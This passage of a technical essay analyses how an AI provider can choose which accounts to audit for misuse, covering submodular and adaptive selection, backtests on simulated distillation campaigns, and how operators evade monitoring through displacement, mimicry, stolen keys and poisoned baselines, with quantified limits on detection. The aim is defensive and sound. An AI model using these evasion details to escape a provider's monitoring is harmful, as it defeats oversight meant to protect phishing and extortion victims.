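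*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) measured the cost of random audits using US tax data from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 tax returns to audit and estimated the average underpayment across all the returns. It received the audit results a year later. In the table, bias is the average error of this estimate, and spread is how much the estimate varied between repetitions.

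| Selection rule | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random, weighted towards high risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Making a tenth of the audits random reduced the bias by more than half and lowered revenue by about 5%, a difference within the margin of error. That is a worthwhile trade, but random audits would be less productive for an AI provider. Almost half of the random tax audits found an underpayment, while nearly every account an AI provider picked at random would belong to a harmless user, whose privacy the audit would invade.

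Choosing risky items more often, while leaving every item some chance of selection, reduces this waste. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It samples posts according to their views and risk scores, has a language model label them, and weights each result by the inverse of the post's selection probability. The share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the risk score to the fourth power made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as using the score itself.

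Rare harms require far more random audits than people can carry out. A team that reads 50 random accounts a week covers 2,600 a year. If none of them is harmful, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1,150 in a million accounts are harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that events with a probability of around 1 in 100,000 require about a million samples.

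A strong model could review that many. Pinterest's system can label more than a million items a day, but at this scale false alarms become the main source of error. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in a thousand breaks the rules, and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand, about half of all flags are false. People would therefore need to check a sample of the flags before a provider used them to estimate P(i). A separate reason to use random audits is that they make it harder for operators to predict what a provider will read.

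### Backtesting the selection

A backtest can show whether a provider's estimates are good enough to use. The provider fills in the table as it would have on a past date, such as 30 June. It then uses several selection rules to choose audits, with the same number of reviewer hours for each rule, and scores the choices on the campaigns that were active from July to December. When filling in the table and choosing audits, it has to exclude anything it learned after 30 June, including account links that investigators discovered in August and any classifier trained on the later campaigns.

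The test should compare CELF with at least three simpler rules. The first ranks accounts by their highest classifier score. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set their cutoffs on a labelled sample of their own conversations, and here that sample has to predate 30 June. The second ranks accounts by traffic, much like choosing the most popular blogs, and would have favoured Alibaba's busy accounts over Moonshot's quieter ones. The third picks accounts at random, which gives a baseline for CELF and the other two rules. If CELF can't beat the ranking by score on later campaigns, filling in the table isn't worth the effort.

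The comparison can still be unfair, because the provider knows only about the later campaigns it found. If classifiers led it to most of them, ranking by score will look better than it is. Bans also cut campaigns short, so the logs don't show the harm a banned operator would otherwise have done. Henderson and colleagues largely avoided these problems because the tax authority had audited every return in their data as part of a random research programme. They could look up what any selection of returns would have found.

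An AI provider could come closer to this by having a strong model review a large random sample from the test months. It could also report results separately for campaigns it learned about from outside tips and insert simulated campaigns whose accounts it knows.

Khilar ran the closest thing to such a test on AI chat logs, inserting simulated distillation campaigns into real conversations from a public dataset. He developed his detectors on 24 weeks of data and then tested them, unchanged, on 17 later weeks. A detector that looked for groups of accounts with similar requests found campaigns that drew their prompts from standard training datasets in 86% to 100% of the later weeks. In the development weeks, methods that judged each account separately caught almost none.

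Khilar's results can also guide the design of a backtest. Thresholds set once on early weeks to give false alarms in 1% of weeks gave them in 12% of later weeks, because ordinary users had changed what they asked about. A provider should therefore repeat the test with several cutoff dates. It should also count independent weeks rather than individual test cases. Khilar saw no false alarms in 960 test windows, but these came from only 24 weeks, so the true rate could have been as high as 12%.

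Detection also depends on the proportion of accounts that are harmful. In Khilar's main tests, the 50 simulated accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored each week. Among 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, none of his detectors had both a low false alarm rate and a good chance of catching the campaign. A realistic test also needs harmless groups that resemble campaigns. When he simulated customers running a standard maths test from several accounts, one detector flagged them about as often as it flagged distillation.

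These experiments compared ways to detect a campaign but didn't test how a team with limited hours should choose which accounts to audit. Ovalle and colleagues tested their classifier on labelled requests and responses, not on campaigns that developed over time. No AI provider appears to have published a backtest of CELF against simpler rankings on its own misuse campaigns.

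## Choosing the next audit after seeing earlier results

The selections described so far were complete before reviewers opened any account. Water engineers have to plan this way because they install their sensors once. Reviewers, however, see the result of each audit before starting the next, and can use it to decide what to read. If they find the phishing campaign in one account, the campaign's other accounts can wait. If they find nothing, the campaign becomes less likely, and it may be better to investigate a different suspicion next.

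### Policies and expected gains

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extended the theory of greedy selection to choices that can depend on earlier results. Its method chooses a *policy*, a rule that picks the next unit based on everything observed so far. For example, a policy might be to audit account 1, then account 3 if the first audit exposed phishing and account 2 if it didn't. A fixed selection is a policy that ignores the results.

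Each unit has a state that only an audit reveals, such as "evidence of phishing" or "nothing found". The provider starts with a probability for every combination of states. After a set of observations ψ, the expected gain of unit s is

Δ(s | ψ) = the average increase in the score from auditing s, given ψ

The score is *adaptive monotone* if this gain is never negative. It is *adaptive submodular* if no possible observation can raise any unit's expected gain. This condition is demanding because a single possible result that makes one later audit more valuable violates it. Whether it holds depends on the probabilities as well as the score, so the same score can satisfy it for one provider and not for another.

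In Golovin and Krause's main example, a planner installs sensors that may fail, one at a time, and learns whether each one works before choosing the next location. Suppose two neighbouring junctions cover the same 100 homes, and a sensor has a 20% chance of failing. At the start, a sensor at either junction has an expected gain of 80 homes. If the planner installs one and it works, the expected gain at the other junction falls to 0. If it fails, the expected gain at the other stays at 80. A location's expected gain never rises as results come in, so the score is adaptive submodular.

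This argument requires sensors to fail independently. If sensors from the same factory tended to work or fail together, finding that one worked would raise the expected gain from placing others at distant junctions.

### The guarantee for adaptive greedy selection

Adaptive greedy selection audits the unit with the largest expected gain, records the result, recalculates the gains and repeats. If the score is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular, and all audits take equally long, this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected score of the best policy with the same number of audits. The best policy can also use earlier results to choose each audit, so it is a harder standard than the best fixed selection.

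The proof resembles the one for fixed selections. Suppose a team has already done some audits and then runs the best policy from its beginning, ignoring the earlier results. On average, the combined audits score at least as high as the best policy alone, because extra audits never lower the expected score. The best policy adds at most k audits, and none can have a higher expected gain than the largest available before the policy starts, because the team already has its earlier observations. That largest gain is therefore at least 1/k of the expected gap between the team's score and the best policy's. Greedy selection chooses the audit with that gain, so the gap shrinks step by step as before.

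Lazy evaluation still works when choices are adaptive. In Golovin and Krause's tests on temperature and traffic sensors, it made adaptive greedy selection roughly 4 to 40 times as fast. The online bound also has an adaptive version.

A weaker guarantee still holds when the probabilities are moderately wrong. If the provider's probability for every combination of states is within 20% of the true one, the unit it picks has at least 0.8/1.2, or two-thirds, of the largest expected gain, and the guarantee falls to 1 − e^(−2/3), or about 49%. Being within 20% for every combination is harder than being within 20% for each campaign, because errors about separate campaigns multiply.

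When audits differ in length, the rule picks the audit with the largest expected gain per hour, and the 63% guarantee holds only if the team can sometimes exceed its budget. If the last audit needs four hours and only one remains, the proof assumes the team runs it with a probability of one in four. The team then stays within its budget on average but sometimes overruns it by three hours.

### Updating the probabilities after one audit

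Suppose that on day five a provider suspects two campaigns. The phishing campaign has a 0.6 probability of being under way and, if it is, would harm 500 more people. The extortion campaign has a 0.4 probability and would harm 250 more. Whether one is under way does not affect the probability of the other. Accounts 1 and 2 would belong to the phishing campaign and account 3 to the extortion campaign. Auditing an account takes an hour and has a 50% chance of missing that account's campaign if it is active, independently of the other audits.

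The expected gain from an audit is 0.6 × 0.5 × 500 = 150 for account 1, also 150 for account 2, and 50 for account 3. The team audits account 1.

The audit has a 70% chance of finding nothing, made up of a 40% chance that there is no phishing and a 30% chance that there is phishing but the reviewer misses it. After a clean result, the probability of phishing is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the expected gain from auditing account 2 is 0.43 × 0.5 × 500, or about 107.

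| Account | Campaign | Expected gain at the start | If account 1 exposes the phishing | If account 1 shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Phishing | 150 | 0 | 107 |
| 3 | Extortion | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The team should audit account 3 after a discovery and account 2 after a clean result. This policy averts 240 harms on average, compared with 225 for the best fixed pair, accounts 1 and 2. Audit times can change the choice. If account 3 took only 25 minutes, its expected gain would be 120 per hour, and the team should audit it next after either result.

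Learning from earlier results adds only 7% here. Golovin and Krause cite an earlier result that, in the sensor problem with independent failures, the best fixed selection achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best policy that adapts to results. A provider whose traffic fits these assumptions could therefore plan a whole day's audits in the morning without losing most of the expected value.

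The score can stop being adaptive submodular if the campaigns are not independent. For example, if the provider knew that exactly one of the two was under way, a clean result at account 1 would raise the probability of extortion from 0.4 to 0.57, and the expected gain from auditing account 3 from 50 to 71.

### When one account points to others

Following links from a confirmed account creates a bigger difficulty. Suppose two accounts share a payment card and are equally likely to be both harmful or both harmless. If the score counts the harmful accounts found, auditing either one first has an expected gain of 0.5. If the first is harmful, the expected gain from auditing the second rises to 1. Golovin and Krause use the same numbers to show that a score can have ordinary diminishing returns in every possible state of the world and still not be adaptive submodular.

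A score that counts campaigns avoids this problem if one confirmed account is enough to stop the whole campaign, because a second account from that campaign then adds nothing to the score. The problem returns if the team has to confirm each account before banning it, or if the first audit produces only a lead.

The loss can be very large. Suppose a provider has 100 linked groups of accounts, and exactly one hides a campaign. A separate record, the index, identifies that group. The index might be an internal report like those the Dark Clark operators wrote with ChatGPT. Reading it doesn't prevent any harm, because the team still has to audit the group before it can act.

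With time for two reviews, a team using greedy selection opens a group first, because each group has a 1% chance of success and reading the index has no immediate chance. If that group is clean, the team opens another, because each of the remaining 99 has a 1/99 chance. Its total chance of success is 2%. A team that reads the index first and then opens the group listed there always succeeds. With 10,000 groups, greedy selection would succeed 0.02% of the time, so it can't be guaranteed to achieve any fixed percentage of the best plan's success rate.

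An engineer could easily add a special rule for a known index, but every fast algorithm does badly on harder versions of the problem. Golovin and Krause describe a treasure hunt with many maps, only one of them real. Each map's message is spread over so many records that reading a few reveals nothing, and solving a mathematical puzzle shows which map is real. A searcher with unlimited computing power can solve the puzzle, read the right map and find the treasure. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm comes within any constant factor of this result.

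Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, proved a similar result for *active search*, which means finding as many members of a rare class as possible. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) extends it to searches in which each additional member of the same class counts for less, which is closer to looking for separate campaigns. Both results concern worst-case inputs, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether a guarantee is possible for some restricted set of problems.

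### Looking ahead and following links

The simplest improvement is to look two audits ahead. For each possible audit, the program works out the best next audit for every possible result. In the index example, reading the index and then the group it names is certain to succeed, so the program reads the index first.

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) gives a smaller example. Two linked accounts are either both harmful or both harmless, and a third is unrelated. The probability of harm is 0.3 for the pair and 0.4 for the third account. With two audits, a greedy program audits the third account and then one of the pair, and finds 0.7 harmful accounts on average. A program that looks two steps ahead audits one of the pair first, then the other if the first is harmful, or the unrelated account if it is not. It finds 2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4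 = 0.88 harmful accounts on average.

Looking two steps ahead may not be enough. If the index were split into two records that revealed nothing separately, a team with three reviews would need to plan all three together to use the index. A program that looked only two steps ahead would open three groups and succeed 3% of the time. Garnett and colleagues proved that looking further ahead can improve the result by any factor, partly because a program that looks two steps ahead can't distinguish a linked pair from a linked group of 200. The computation also grows quickly with each added step. With a thousand accounts, looking two steps ahead involves about 4 million combinations of audits and results, and looking three steps ahead involves about 8 billion.

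Jiang and colleagues developed a way to take the whole budget into account with less computation. For each candidate, their program calculates how the possible results would change the probabilities, then assumes that all the remaining audits will be used at once on the items most likely to be targets. In the index example with two reviews, reading the index scores 1 and opening a group scores 0.02. The method would still miss the split index, because neither half changes any probability by itself.

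Jiang and colleagues tested the method on searches for active drug compounds, with 500 tests among more than 100,000 candidates. With one way of describing the molecules, it found 303 active compounds on average, compared with 297 for looking two steps ahead and 289 for greedy selection. With another, the figures were 276, 261 and 255. The method found fewer compounds than the two-step approach at first, while it explored, but more later. These gains are useful but modest, and they come from a setting where the targets don't try to avoid detection. The paper also warns that planning ahead may do harm if the probability model is wrong.

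Another solution is to treat a linked group as a single unit, so that no leads remain once reviewers have read it. But reviewers then waste time on the rest of the group when the first account is clean. In the example from Garnett and colleagues, reading both linked accounts finds 0.6 harmful accounts on average, fewer than greedy selection finds.

A better unit would be "read one account, and read the linked one only if the first is harmful". On average, this takes 1.3 audits and finds 0.6 harmful accounts, or 0.46 per audit. That is more than the 0.4 from the unrelated account, so even a greedy program would start with the linked pair. A provider could define similar units for other records that often contain leads, such as payment details followed by the accounts they connect.

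A team can't predict exactly how long following links will take, so it should reserve some time for it. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week, plans 30 one-hour audits and keeps ten hours for links. If 5% of audits confirm a harmful account, and tracing each account's links takes six hours, the team needs an average of nine hours a week for tracing. But in about 45% of weeks it will confirm at least two accounts and need 12 hours or more. It could then postpone the least valuable planned audits, and in quiet weeks it could use the reserve for extra ones. The reserve may well be worthwhile, since investigators who know part of a campaign can sometimes find most of its other accounts.

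### Several reviewers at once

Ten reviewers who start at the same time can't use each other's results to choose what to audit. Suppose 1,023 accounts belong to ten campaigns with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 accounts, and the provider doesn't know which accounts belong to which campaign. Auditing any account exposes its whole campaign. One reviewer who does ten audits in sequence can skip every exposed account and find all ten campaigns. Ten reviewers who each open a random account at the same time find about 3.7 on average, because half of the accounts belong to the largest campaign.

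Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, used a construction like this to prove that a few large batches can't guarantee any constant share of the best policy's score. With n units to choose from, the number of batches has to grow at least as fast as log n. For k audits, about log n × log k batches are enough to get nearly 63% of the best policy's score, but the batches must vary in size. With a fixed size of r, the guarantee can worsen by a factor of roughly r/(log r)².

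With this method, the team uses a ratio to decide when to stop adding units to a batch. It divides the expected gain of the best unit to add now by the average gain if the team could see the pending results before choosing. When this ratio falls below 1 − ε, the team waits for the results. A larger ε means fewer waits but a lower guarantee, which is 63% minus ε.

In the phishing example, suppose one reviewer has started on account 1 and another is free. There is a 30% chance that the first audit will make account 2 worthless, so account 2 has an expected gain of 0.7 × 107 = 75, compared with 50 for account 3. If the second reviewer waited for the result before choosing, the expected gain would be 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 107 = 90. The ratio of the gain from starting now to the gain from waiting is 75/90, or 0.83. The second reviewer should start on account 2 immediately if ε is 0.2, but wait if ε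 is 0.1.

In ten of their drug searches, Jiang and colleagues measured how many fewer active compounds were found when tests were chosen in batches instead of one at a time. The table shows how many each method found with 500 tests.

| Batch size | Greedy selection | Budget-aware search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 295 |
| 10 | 264 | 296 |
| 50 | 240 | 281 |
| 100 | 208 | 264 |

Testing compounds in batches of ten barely reduced the number found, but with batches of 100, greedy selection found 23% fewer than with single tests. A provider with ten reviewers might therefore lose little by choosing ten audits at a time, although it should check this on its own past campaigns. An overnight run in which a strong model audits thousands of accounts could lose much more, and splitting the run into several rounds would help.

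Jiang and colleagues also tried filling a batch one item at a time, guessing the result of each item already in it. Assuming every pending result would be negative usually worked best. This assumption lowers the estimated chances that similar items are positive, so the batch includes a wider variety of items. A score that counts campaigns doesn't need this assumption, because averaging over the pending results already reduces the value of a second phishing account from 150 to 75.

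The guarantee of nearly 63% doesn't cover scores that subtract points for false alarms, because they aren't monotone. Tang (2021) developed a batch method for such scores in *Partial-Adaptive Submodular Maximization*. Esfandiari and colleagues showed that capping a score doesn't always preserve adaptive submodularity, contrary to what Golovin and Krause wrote. The guarantee therefore may not cover capped scores either, including those that give partial credit for campaigns that auditors can recognise only from several accounts.

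## How users' reactions to auditing undo the guarantee

All the guarantees so far, including those for audits chosen one at a time, assume that auditing reveals campaigns without changing them. That is reasonable for water and blogs, since contaminants and stories don't respond to monitoring. But an operator who loses accounts to audits has good reason to act differently next time.

*Adaptation* is any change in operators' behaviour that results from auditing or from the bans that follow it. An operator may move to accounts or services that nobody audits (displacement) or make its requests look more like those of ordinary users (mimicry). The operator may also contaminate the provider's baseline, the past traffic the provider uses to judge what is normal. The only form of adaptation that helps the provider is deterrence, in which the operator decides that the campaign isn't worth the risk.

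### A score that depends on where auditors look

The score used so far weights each campaign by a fixed probability, P(i). If operators adapt, the weight has to be P(i | A), the probability of campaign i when the provider audits selection A:

R(A) = Σᵢ P(i | A) × [πᵢ(∞) − πᵢ(T(i, A))]

The proof of diminishing returns no longer works for this score. Each campaign's score is submodular, and a weighted sum of these scores is also submodular if the weights are fixed. But the weights can now change whenever the provider adds a unit, and the proof doesn't limit how much those changes raise or lower the unit's gain.

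The new formula also lowers the score when audits deter misuse. In the earlier example, the phishing campaign has a probability of 0.6 and would harm 1,000 people if nobody detected it. Auditing account 1 reduces this to 100 people, for a score of 540. Suppose the audits also deter some operators, so that the probability falls to 0.3. The score then drops to 270, even though the expected number of people harmed has fallen from 60 to 30.

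To give credit for deterrence, the score has to compare the expected harm with and without audits:

V(A) = Σᵢ P(i | ∅) × πᵢ(∞) − Σᵢ P(i | A) × πᵢ(T(i, A))

Here ∅ means auditing nothing. In the example, deterrence raises V from 540 to 570. V equals the original score if audits don't affect the probabilities, but otherwise it may be neither monotone nor submodular.

To calculate V, a provider has to predict how operators will respond to each selection, and more than one response may be plausible. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) therefore scores an audit policy by the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. An equilibrium is a combination of responses in which no agent would gain by changing only its own.

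### When a second audit is worth more than the first

Suppose the operator of a campaign can reach a model by two routes, x and y, such as two pools of accounts. The campaign would harm 100 people by either route. The operator knows which routes the provider audits and uses x unless the provider audits it.

| Routes audited | What the operator does | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| None | Uses x | 0 |
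| x | Uses y | 0 |
| y | Uses x | 0 |
| x and y | Gives up | 100 |

Auditing averts all the harm if it covers both routes and none if it covers only one. Returns therefore increase with the second audit, so greedy selection has no basis for choosing either route first. The click farm caused the same difficulty, but there the provider could pool evidence from several accounts. Here one audit would be conclusive if the operator stayed on the audited route.

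A provider that relied on past campaigns wouldn't notice the problem. Its records show a campaign on route x, so auditing x appears to avert 100 harms and auditing y appears to add nothing. CELF selects x, and according to the online bound, no selection could do better. The campaign's operator then uses y, and the audit averts nothing.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, analyse a similar choice by loan applicants. In their example, an applicant can qualify by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6, faking income at a cost of 0.3, or faking assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who gets the loan. The applicant adds the expected loss from being caught to the cost of each fake, then chooses the option with the lowest total. The paper gives the first and last rows of this table, and the same arithmetic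 gives the other two.

| Chance of detecting fake income | Chance of detecting fake assets | Total cost of faking income | Total cost of faking assets | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.4 | 0.3 | Fake assets |
| 5% | 40% | 0.4 | 1.0 | Fake income |
| 40% | 5% | 1.1 | 0.3 | Fake assets |
| 40% | 40% | 1.1 | 1.0 | Earn the credential |

The lender gets an honest application only if it tightens both checks. If it has a fixed budget for checks, and different applicants can fake different, overlapping sets of features, choosing what to check is very hard. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove this by comparing it to finding the k people in a social network with the most friendships among them. Each feature corresponds to a person and each applicant to a friendship, because the lender has to check both of an applicant's features to deter that applicant. Under a standard assumption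 in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. A provider whose operators behave like this therefore has no worst-case guarantee to replace the 63% one.

This result depends on the fixed budget. If the lender can buy any number of checks at a set price each, a fast algorithm finds the exact optimum. The problem is also manageable when there are only a few routes to check. The proof assumes that catching people who cheat anyway counts for little or nothing, though this is a large part of what audits achieve. It is not known whether the problem remains hard when those catches count in full.

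Returns don't always increase when an opponent can respond. Zhou, Jiang and Shen (2026), in *Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction*, study opponents who reorganise their operations after someone disrupts part of a network. When the disruption cuts supplies, each further cut adds at least as much to the opponent's costs as it would have alone. For example, suppose an operator needs 100 accounts, and three resellers each have 100 for sale, at $1, $2 and $10 per account. Shutting down only the cheapest reseller costs the operator an extra $100, shutting down only the middle one costs it nothing, and shutting down both costs it an extra $900.

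Zhou and colleagues show that when disruptions make links slower or more expensive, whether returns diminish depends on where those links are. The same is true of audits. Returns diminish when audits cover steps that every campaign must go through. For example, if every phishing campaign has to use the model to write emails and later to sort stolen passwords, an audit that stops either step is enough, and auditing the other adds little. Returns increase when audits cover routes that can replace each other.

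### When an extra audit makes things worse

Suppose a provider quietly monitors route x and would catch the operator there before the campaign harmed anyone, so V is 100. The provider then adds a round of audits on route y and bans the accounts it finds. The operator hears about the bans and moves to route z, which the provider can't audit. The campaign harms all 100 people, so the extra audits reduce V to 0. If the safeguards on z are also weaker, the campaign might harm 150 people. V would then be −50, which is worse than if the provider had audited nothing.

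This breaks the proof for greedy selection, which assumes that adding the best selection to the units already chosen can't lower the score. Some methods, including the one by Tang mentioned earlier, allow the score to fall but still require diminishing returns. This example meets that requirement, but a case where an operator has interchangeable routes does not.

Routes like z exist. Anthropic found that researchers tied to state institutions of concern routinely get around its access controls. Their methods include using relays, using services that retain no data, and switching to other companies' models. An operator can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no provider keeps logs.

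### What operators have done when blocked

The clearest example of displacement is Alibaba's switch to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. The value of such a ban depends on how long it interrupts the campaign, and Anthropic doesn't report how long that was. In the phishing example, the provider expects a ban after day one to avert 900 harms. If the operator returns a day later on accounts that nobody audits, the ban averts only 100.

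Operators also move between models. Anthropic describes how Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the model's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A safeguard caused this move, not an audit, but it bears on what the score should include. A provider that counts only harm done with its own models would treat Zhipu's move to a competitor as harm averted, even if the total was unchanged.

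Some operators use the accounts of honest customers. The same report describes an attacker who stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic suspects the attacker of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters. The account behind a stolen key may have years of ordinary use, so its history gives a provider no reason to select it for audit.

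Adapting is also becoming easier. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. The group was reacting to security software, but an operator could automate its response to bans in much the same way. Detection times from campaigns run by hand would then be a poor guide to detection times for automated ones.

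These cases don't show how common displacement is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it can see a move only when an operator returns or leaves some trace of where they went. An operator who gives up looks the same in a provider's logs as one who switches to a competitor, so deterrence and displacement are easy to confuse.

Khilar, whose simulated distillation campaigns were discussed earlier, tried a way to detect displacement between accounts. His program slowed down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checked whether similar requests from other accounts increased in those weeks. When the group contained about half of a campaign's accounts, the program detected every simulated campaign that moved its work to its other accounts. But it also raised false alarms in 82% to 98% of runs with harmless teams that shared work between accounts. The test also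 takes 12 weeks, slows down honest customers and can't detect moves to another provider.

### Campaigns that resemble ordinary traffic

Khilar mainly asked what a provider can learn from requests alone, once an operator has hidden the payment and network details that would link its accounts. He used English messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised internet address as an account. Each simulated campaign had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week, so no account was busier than a typical user. His detectors built a profile of each account's topics, compared it with the previous month's traffic, and looked for groups of accounts that differed from that traffic in the same way.

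The detection rates of 86% to 100% reported earlier were for campaigns that made no attempt to blend in. When half of each account's requests were ordinary, two of the three main detectors caught no campaigns in the same 17 weeks. The third looks for accounts whose topics shift in the same direction, however slightly. It caught 50% to 57% of these campaigns in the main test, and 96% when it covered all the accounts active in a week. None of the three detected more than 4% of campaigns made up entirely of real users' requests, weighted towards useful subjects.

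Ordinary users also act in groups. Students ask about the same homework, and companies send near-identical requests from several accounts. A detector that looks for unusual groups will always find some, so it can pick out a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than that week's most distinctive harmless group.

Khilar proves a limit that applies to any test based on requests alone. Suppose a harmless group appears in a share b of weeks, its requests have exactly the same statistical distribution as the campaign's, and they are independent of everyone else's. If the test gives false alarms in at most a share α of weeks without a campaign, then:

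chance of detecting the campaign ≤ α / b

A week with the campaign looks exactly like a week with the harmless group, so the test has the same chance of raising an alarm in both. Suppose the harmless group appears in a share b of weeks. If the chance of an alarm in those weeks were higher than α/b, the group alone would cause false alarms in more than a share α of all weeks. With α at 1% and a harmless group that appears in a fifth of weeks, the test can detect at most 5% of campaigns. If the group is there every week, the limit is 1%, the same as the false alarm rate.

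Relays are the case most likely to occur in practice, because they forward real people's requests. Khilar didn't simulate them, and an account that mixes requests from many people may still look different from an account with one user. The limit also doesn't apply to evidence from outside the requests, such as payments or network addresses.

Imperfect mimicry mainly delays detection. If D is the average amount of evidence for the campaign that each week provides, and α is the false alarm rate, the best test needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks. At a 1% false alarm rate, that is 4.6 weeks when D is 1 and about 18 weeks when D is 0.25. Detection after 18 weeks may still help against distillation that continues for months, but not against phishing that lasts ten days. Estimates of detection time based on past campaigns will therefore be too short if later operators blend in better.

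Mimicry also makes a campaign less useful to its operator. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected. With 3,000 requests, the easily detected maths campaign raised the model's score on a school-maths test by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4. Monitoring can therefore prevent some harm without catching anyone, by making operators waste requests. But this result comes from one small model and one test of 400 problems. Another model, which already had the skill, gained nearly ten points from 100 requests, whether or not half of them were ordinary.

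### Finding the rest of a small campaign

None of Khilar's detectors was usable when campaign accounts made up 2.5% of the population or less. But in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, a campaign's accounts still scored above the alarm threshold if Khilar told the program which accounts to score. Without that information, one of his main detectors increasingly picked harmless groups instead. A version that examined many groups did better, but at the false alarm rate he measured, it would flag about 160 harmless accounts a week in a population of 100,000.

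Finding a campaign's accounts is much easier once some of them are known. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000, Khilar gave the program 30% of a campaign's accounts, and it recovered 96% to 100% of the full set by adding the accounts whose topics most closely followed those of the known ones. The conditions were favourable, since he set the thresholds using the test data and told the program how large the campaign was. Even so, the result suggests that a few confirmed accounts are much more useful if the provider searches for the others before a ban prompts the operator to move.

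The data limit how far these figures apply to a provider. WildChat contains consumer chats, not the automated traffic that distillation usually involves, and one internet address may serve several people. Khilar excluded accounts with few requests, which a patient operator might use to avoid detection. Of the 184 predictions he recorded before running his experiments, 74 failed, so intuition about which detectors will work is not very reliable here.

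### Campaigns that become part of the baseline

A provider that compares this week's traffic with earlier weeks assumes those weeks were mostly clean. If a campaign was already growing then, the provider will treat some of the campaign's activity as normal.

In Khilar's 17 later weeks, the detector that coped best with mimicry caught 98% of campaigns that started suddenly, but only 32% of those that had grown gradually over the previous eight weeks. The other two detectors' catch rates fell from 89% to 0% and from 80% to 2%. A longer history didn't solve the problem. With a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is the score that only 1% of past samples exceeded, so a campaign present in just over 1% of them can set the threshold by itself.

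Here operators bias the records, whether or not they intend to, unlike in the feedback loop described earlier, where the bias comes from auditors' choice of where to look. CELF can't correct for the operators' bias because a campaign that the provider has accepted as normal doesn't appear in the table.

### Assuming diminishing returns

Some researchers still derive the 63% guarantee when the people being audited respond to audits. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) study organisations that train a shared model by sending updates to a central server without sharing their data. Some participants may game the system by improving their measured performance without improving the model, and the server can audit only a limited number of participants in each period. Kim and colleagues define the value of auditing a group as the expected reduction in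 gaming, including gaming that audits deter, and assume that this value is monotone and submodular. The standard proof then gives the guarantee for greedy selection.

The theorem is correct, but its guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumption of submodularity. Kim and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that, in standard models, an additional audit typically reduces risk by less once auditors have covered the riskiest participants. That doesn't establish submodularity, because gains can shrink under almost any score when the server audits the most valuable participants first. Submodularity requires that the value of auditing a given participant never rises when the server audits others as well, and displacement can make it rise.

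Whether deterrence has diminishing returns depends partly on how operators differ. A single operator usually gives up once the chance of detection reaches some threshold. If that threshold is 15%, raising the chance from 0 to 10% has no effect, but raising it to 20% stops the operator's campaign. Across many operators with different thresholds, the number deterred may rise more gradually. Suppose that, out of 100 operators, 50 give up at a 5% chance of detection, 30 at 10% and 20 at 15%. Each increase of five percentage points then deters fewer operators than the one before, whereas each would deter more if the numbers were 20, 30 and 50.

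Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a general version of this. Deterrence has diminishing returns if operators can't switch routes and if deterring the operators at a higher threshold is worth no more than deterring those at a lower one. They also assume that each additional audit costs at least as much as the one before.

Some operators may not be deterred by any chance of detection. In the same model, an operator gives up only if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is at least as large as the gain from continuing. If continuing is worth $10 per account and losing an account costs $5, even certain detection won't deter the operator. It is therefore hard to deter operators who use disposable accounts, although audits can still interrupt their campaigns.

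Harsher penalties would deter more operators, but they may also drive away honest customers. Kim and colleagues describe a range of penalties strong enough to stop harmful gaming and mild enough to allow useful cooperation. They try to prove that such a penalty always exists, but their assumptions don't guarantee it. Suppose misuse is worth $10 to an operator and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a penalty. Stopping it then takes a penalty of $100. If honest customers gain only $1 from sharing work between accounts, and this also adds 10 points to their chance of a penalty, a $10 penalty is enough to stop them, so any penalty that deters the operator also deters them. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues where 30% of participants gamed the system, making penalties five times as strong reduced the welfare lost to gaming only from about 67% to 64%.

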